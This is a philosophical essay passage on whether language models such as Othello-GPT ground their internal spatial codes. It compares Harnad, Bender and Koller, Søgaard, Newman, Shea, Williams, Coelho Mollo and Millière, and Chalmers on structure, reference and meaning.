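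Prompting a model to imagine seeing is like asking someone blind from birth to describe a flamingo before sorting it with other animals. The description draws out knowledge that the name alone doesn't, and that knowledge may be useful. When a model answered questions about images from captions alone, the prompt raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%. But the model still can't take in an image, so it hasn't acquired a new sense.

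### What easy, slow or failed transfer would mean

Nobody has yet run Molyneux's test properly on Othello-GPT. Researchers could train a second network on unlabelled pictures of boards, match its codes for the squares to Othello-GPT's, and measure how many labelled squares the match needs. If both codes preserve the board's layout, one labelled square off the two long diagonals should be enough, because it picks out one of the four arrangements that fit the legal games. If Othello-GPT's codes are arbitrary, the match would need a label for nearly every square.

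A control like Patel and Pavlick's would use pictures in which every square appears in a fixed but random place. If the match were just as easy with those, it would probably depend on something other than layout, such as how early each square tends to fill.

Easy transfer would be strong evidence of a structural correspondence, and stronger for a network than for a person or a chick, because a network that has only received moves can't have an inborn link between moves and pictures. But the match would have to come directly from the codes, since a program with only a list of capture rules could also find the board by a long search, much as a player of Number Scrabble can work out the magic square. The codes would also match a grid of musical tones just as easily, so success wouldn't show that they are about a board.

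Slow transfer could mean that the network has to learn each square separately, or that it needs time to learn to process pictures, as may have been true of the newly sighted children. Withholding the labels for some squares would distinguish these explanations. If the network is given labels for 20 squares and places the other 40 correctly, it is using relations between squares. If it does no better than chance on the other 40, it is learning each square separately.

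A complete failure would be the hardest result to interpret. The pictures might be too poor, or the two codes might both be spatial but organised differently, like the six-fold pattern in sighted people's brains and the four-fold pattern in blind people's. The weak match between moves and pictures in Chen and colleagues' study is similarly ambiguous, because their image network saw one board at a time and didn't know whose turn it was.

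## The symbol grounding debate: is the right structure enough?

A code that matches an Othello board perfectly would match a game of tones with the same structure equally well, so the match can't establish what the code is about. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), the best-known statement of this difficulty, describes trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, never to anything the learner understands.

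Harnad thinks learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone would be difficult but possible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts and secret codes. But codebreakers already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language with only the dictionary, and that any system that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Such a system combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens, as they can the words in a book, but then the meaning comes from the people. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could mean something without an interpreter.

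### A foundation in the senses

Harnad's solution starts with two kinds of non-symbolic representation. *Iconic* representations are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes a horse projects onto the eye. People can use them to judge how alike two horses are, but not to recognise a horse, because there are too many iconic representations and they blend into one another. Recognition requires a *categorical* representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things like mules and donkeys. The word "horse" is then a name for this category.

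Once some words have this foundation, others can be learned from descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that a dictionary stops being circular once the reader has learned enough of its defining words some other way.

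This account fits the evidence from blind people fairly well. Kelli could connect words for places and directions to walking and touching, so the foundation doesn't have to be visual. People born blind can also learn colour words indirectly, through other words they have connected to the world.

Language models have no such foundation, and Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, concludes that they don't understand language. Their words have only indirect grounding, which depends on the direct grounding that people have. Harnad is surprised by how well the models do without direct grounding, and suspects that language itself helps. For example, in a very large body of text, the form of sentences may partly mirror what they describe. Harnad's test for grounding is whether a robot could do everything a person can do in the world, as well as talk about it, which a text-only conversation can't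 show.

Othello-GPT isn't a symbol system in Harnad's strict sense, because it is a neural network and doesn't follow explicit rules. In 1990 Harnad even proposed neural networks as the mechanism that could learn categories from the senses, but that doesn't help a network that receives only arbitrary tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that replacing symbols with vectors, or lists of numbers, doesn't remove the difficulty, since the numbers in a language model seem to connect only to other numbers.

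### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry into an argument about language models in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the islanders in the other's place. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

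1. The octopus receives only signals, so it can learn only the patterns among them.
2. The meaning of a message is a relation between the signals and what the sender intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside the messages, such as coconuts.
3. The patterns among the signals don't determine that relation.
4. So the octopus can't learn what the messages mean, however intelligent it is.
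5. A language model trained only on text is in the octopus's position.
6. So it can't learn what text means.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually be found out, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. This prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because it is about what the replies mean rather than how good they are.

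The second premise combines two issues, whether a model's words connect to things in the world and whether the model intends to communicate anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) keeps these apart. A system with no intentions could still have an internal code that is about coconuts or a board. So the premise that matters for Othello-GPT is the third, that patterns don't determine what they are about.

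Othello is an unusually favourable case for rejecting that premise, because the rules and the list of moves determine the whole board position. The octopus, by contrast, can't tell whether it is raining on an island unless somebody mentions it.

### What patterns in text might determine

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard rejected the third premise in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023). Things that go together in the world also tend to be mentioned together, so codes learned from text should have much the same arrangement as codes learned from seeing the things. If the arrangement is irregular enough, there is only one way to match the two sets of codes.

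Suppose the octopus has a code for "coconut" that is close to its codes for "palm" and "milk" and far from its code for "anchor". It then comes ashore and learns to recognise the things on the island by sight. It could look for the matching between its codes and these things that best preserves the distances, and so work out which things are coconuts without anyone pointing to one.

The reply is strongest for a whole language, which has tens of thousands of words and presumably little symmetry. It is weaker for Othello, where four ways of matching the codes to a board fit equally well. The evidence is also limited, because Yuan and Søgaard matched move-trained models only with each other.

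A more basic difficulty is that the matching needs a second set of codes that already connects to coconuts, here through the octopus's eyes. Søgaard's argument shows that the octopus might need very little help to learn what "coconut" refers to, which is a serious point against Bender and Koller, but it doesn't show that the octopus's code referred to coconuts while the octopus was still under water. Søgaard could answer that the text had already determined the matching, and so what the code referred to. That answer works only if the right structure is enough for reference.

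Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoid the grounding problem in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) by denying that meaning requires reference. On their view, the meaning of a concept lies in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes this as an alternative to explaining meaning by reference or truth. This view is very plausible for a word such as "and", whose meaning seems to consist entirely of how people reason with it. Harnad likewise exempts words such as "if" from the grounding problem, because they have rules of use and don't refer to anything.

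Applied to Othello-GPT, the view implies that the code for "D5 is yours" gets its meaning from its role. For instance, together with certain other codes, it makes D6 a legal move. Shuffling the names of the squares wouldn't change this role, so the meaning would stay the same. But the code for a tone would have exactly the same role in the game of tones, so role alone can't make the code about a square. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general form of this objection in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something beyond coherence has to explain why ours fits our world.

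### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world. He argued that any collection with enough members can be given any structure we like, so saying that something has a certain structure tells us almost nothing about it.

Suppose four squares, A, B, C and D, are in a row. The relation "next to" holds between A and B, B and C, and C and D. We can pair the squares with four things in a kitchen.

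| Square | Paired with |
|---|---|
| A | Kettle |
| B | Spoon |
| C | Plate |
| D | Jar |

We can invent a relation called "blipping" that holds, in both directions, between the kettle and the spoon, the spoon and the plate, and the plate and the jar, and between no other things. Two things in the kitchen then blip each other exactly when their paired squares are adjacent, so the kitchen has the structure of the row. We learn nothing about the kitchen from this except that it contains at least four things.

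The same recipe works for any relation *R* on any collection. Let *f* pair each member with a different thing from somewhere else, and define a new relation *S* by

*S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ⇔ *R*(*x*, *y*)

If we can invent relations between activations to mirror the relations between board squares, the two structures match by definition. Any 64 of Othello-GPT's 512 activations would then share the board's structure, even before the model has learned anything.

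Researchers have to choose the relation in advance to make a substantial claim. Lee and colleagues did this when they measured how similar the codes of neighbouring squares are. Their result could have come out differently, so Newman's objection doesn't make it trivial. Søgaard's matching isn't trivial either, because it compares distances that researchers can measure on both sides.

Given the objection, such a result still doesn't show what the codes represent. Even if we allow only natural relations, a grid of codes matches many grids in the world, including chessboards, the blocks of a planned city and the 64 tones. The network also might not use the similarities that researchers measured.

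### Structure that a system uses

To solve this problem, Shea counts a correspondence only if the system *exploits* it, as the rat with spreading activity does and the list-searching rat doesn't. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) draws on Shea to separate two requirements.

*Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the relations between internal states, not only to each state separately. Shea illustrates its absence with the colour of neurons. A brain's neurons may differ slightly in hue, and the differences might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.

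*Success relevance* means that the system does well at its tasks because its internal relations match the external ones. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't explain how well the frog catches flies, even if its brain uses the distances between those patterns.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When language models answered questions about capital cities, one layer added a vector that changed "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the activations for "China" produced "Beijing". This suggests the models use a consistent offset between countries and capitals, though the edit had no effect in 37% of cases.

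Success relevance is harder to show because the patterns in text resemble the world. If a model's codes for colour words have the same arrangement as colours, the model may be relying only on patterns in how people use the words, and the match with colours would be a side effect. To separate these explanations, Williams looks for cases where the patterns in text differ from the facts. For instance, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

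They would also have to decide what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and few people hear about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write next. Following Shea, Williams settles such cases by looking at what shaped the system's behaviour. Evolution preserved the frog's habit of snapping at small black things in the air because they were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Next-token prediction rewards a model for producing likely text, whether or not it is true. If further training then favours answers that people rate as honest and helpful, truth becomes part of the model's task.

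A model trained only to predict text could still use a match between its internal structure and the world to make its predictions. Williams points to a 2023 experiment, *More than Correlation*, that comes close to the right test. Researchers pushed two models' activations for a city away from those a probe associated with its true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. But the experiment scored answers by whether they were true, although the models' task was to predict text. It also didn't compare geography with the alternative explanation, patterns in how people use place names. The models may therefore rely on geography or on word associations that resemble it.

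### Causes and selected functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière approach the problem by distinguishing five things that people call grounding:

| Kind | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation to the thing it represents |
| Sensorimotor | A representation to other representations from the senses and movement |
| Relational | A word to other words |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding to another's |
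| Epistemic | A word to stored information |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. If someone connects the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse, we still have to explain what makes the image about horses.

In one thought experiment, millions of people wear an implant from birth that records everything they see, hear, feel and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect its codes for words to many sights, sounds and movements. But it would only ever have received recordings, much as a language model has only ever received text. If receiving records of things instead of the things themselves prevents a system from referring to them, then neither the network nor the language model can refer to them.

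This is a good argument against treating stored images as the foundation. It is weaker against Harnad's current test, because the network that learns from recordings can't pick out a horse in a field and walk up to it, and a robot could.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from theories of biological representation. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire.

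The causal link may be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. Language models could be connected to the world in the same way, through what people write. Williams sees a significant hurdle because people so often write about things that are absent, false or fictional, which weakens the connection between a word's appearance and the presence of what it names. Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

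For selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière relied mainly on training with human ratings in the 2023 version, and partly on tasks that a user sets by giving examples in a prompt. They considered next-token prediction alone too confined to language. In a later blog post about the finished paper, they suggest that prediction may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board because doing so helps it predict the next move.

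*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* looks for grounding entirely inside the network. It traces grounding to attention heads in the middle layers, which gather information about the environment to help predict words. But these heads can gather only what is already in the network's input, so the study explains how a network connects one part of its input to another, which isn't referential grounding.

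### A board, a game or strings of moves

Othello-GPT's record might represent the discs on a physical board, a position in an abstract game, or only facts about strings of moves.

The physical board is the least plausible candidate for what the best-studied network represents, because a program generated its training games and no one placed any discs. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, people supply the bridge principles that link tokens to squares, which is the kind of outside interpretation Harnad wanted to do without. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the network's record as a model of an external state, which is reasonable if that state is whatever the program tracked to decide which moves were legal.

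The version trained on championship games has a better claim to represent real discs, since people presumably made those moves on boards. This is slightly odd, because its internal record of the board is also harder to read. Even so, training rewarded that network only for predicting the written record of moves. If a player had put a disc on C4 and an official had written down C5, training would have rewarded the network for predicting C5, as it would reward a language model for predicting "Warsaw".

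In that example, the moves and the rules together determine the position, so any state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated fact about the string of moves. The two always match in legal games, so Williams's test can't be applied directly. Although this might seem to favour the string as the right answer, describing the state that way doesn't explain much. That particular fact about the string is worth tracking because the program used the position to choose each next move. The abstract game therefore explains why tracking it helps with prediction, and nothing simpler seems to.

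The record also meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions reasonably well if it is about the abstract game. Positions in the program caused the strings, so the network's states carry information about those positions. Training could have favoured states that track who owns each disc, because ownership determines which moves are legal. The moves were random, so tracking who was playing well would not have helped predict them. Li and colleagues' edits show that the record affects the network's predictions.

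None of this establishes that the network represents the board's layout through the arrangement of its codes. The edits changed the contents of the record, but Williams's first requirement concerns the relations between codes. Othello-GPT probably represents who owns each of 64 places in an abstract game, and whether it exploits a spatial correspondence is still unknown. An abstract game can have a geometry, in which places are next to each other or in line, without being located in physical space.

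On accounts that depend on history, if musicians had produced the same strings by playing the game of tones, the trained network's record would be about tones, even though its weights would be identical. This is uncomfortable, and some people will reject such accounts because the difference could never affect what the network does. They would then have to say that the record is about squares and tones equally, or about neither, which amounts to saying that it is about the abstract game. Both approaches give that answer for the network trained on random games.

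### Whether thought needs the senses

Harnad's position draws on the old philosophical idea that all thought ultimately comes from the senses. Chalmers argues against this idea by asking whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar being, a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air, sees and touches nothing, and still knows that he exists.

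Chalmers finds no contradiction in a pure thinker, one without senses, that does arithmetic. He then considers reasons it might still be impossible. One is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory representations, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that all thought depends on connections to the environment. That may well be true of thoughts about water, but it is hard to see why it would be true of the thought that two and two make four. Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview rather than a proof, and someone who thinks that arithmetic grows out of handling objects won't find it decisive. But it does shift the burden of proof to those who say that a system without senses can't think at all.

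Chalmers thinks that part of our ordinary concept of space probably depends on perceiving it, as our concept of red depends on seeing red. A pure thinker, which has no senses, would then lack that part, but it could still have a mathematical concept of space, made up of relations such as distance and betweenness. People blind from birth aren't pure thinkers, because they perceive space through touch and movement.

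A spatial representation requires only the mathematical part, so a lack of senses doesn't rule one out for Othello-GPT or a language model. This argument doesn't show that they have one, and Chalmers doesn't argue that language models think.

Chalmers adds that a thinker who could also use language would be able to refer to particular things. It could think about Barack Obama after reading about him, because Obama himself is one of the causes of how people use his name. If two such thinkers were physically identical, but one lived on Earth and the other on a planet where the liquid called "water" had a different chemical make-up, each would refer to the liquid its own community talks about. As with the tones, two systems can be identical inside and still refer to different things.

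Adding senses may also change a model's abilities less than expected. Chalmers notes that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 typically did about equally well on standardised tests. So good performance on text is a poor guide to whether a system has sensory grounding.

### What each position requires

A code with the right structure represents an abstract space if the system uses that structure, but this isn't enough to make the code about a particular board or city. The table lists what each position would require of a model's spatial code.

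| Position | What would make the code grounded | Could inspecting the model's internals show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | The system can pick out places and things through its own senses and movements, or has learned the code from words grounded in that way | No. It also takes tests of what the system can do in the world |
| Bender and Koller | A connection to what people intend to communicate about places | No. Training on text or moves alone rules it out |
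| Søgaard | An arrangement so much like that of the places that only one matching fits | Mostly, if researchers have codes for the places to compare it with |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The right role among the system's other concepts, with no need for reference | Yes, together with the system's behaviour |
| Shea and Williams | The system uses relations among its codes and succeeds because they match relations among the places | Partly. Edits can show that it uses the relations, but training history determines what counts as success |
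| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The code carries information about the places, perhaps indirectly, and training selected it for doing so | Partly. Edits can show that the information affects behaviour, but its source and the reason for its selection are facts about history |
| Chalmers | For a mathematical concept of space, the right internal role. For reference to particular places, a causal link, which language can provide | Perhaps for the mathematical concept, but not for reference |
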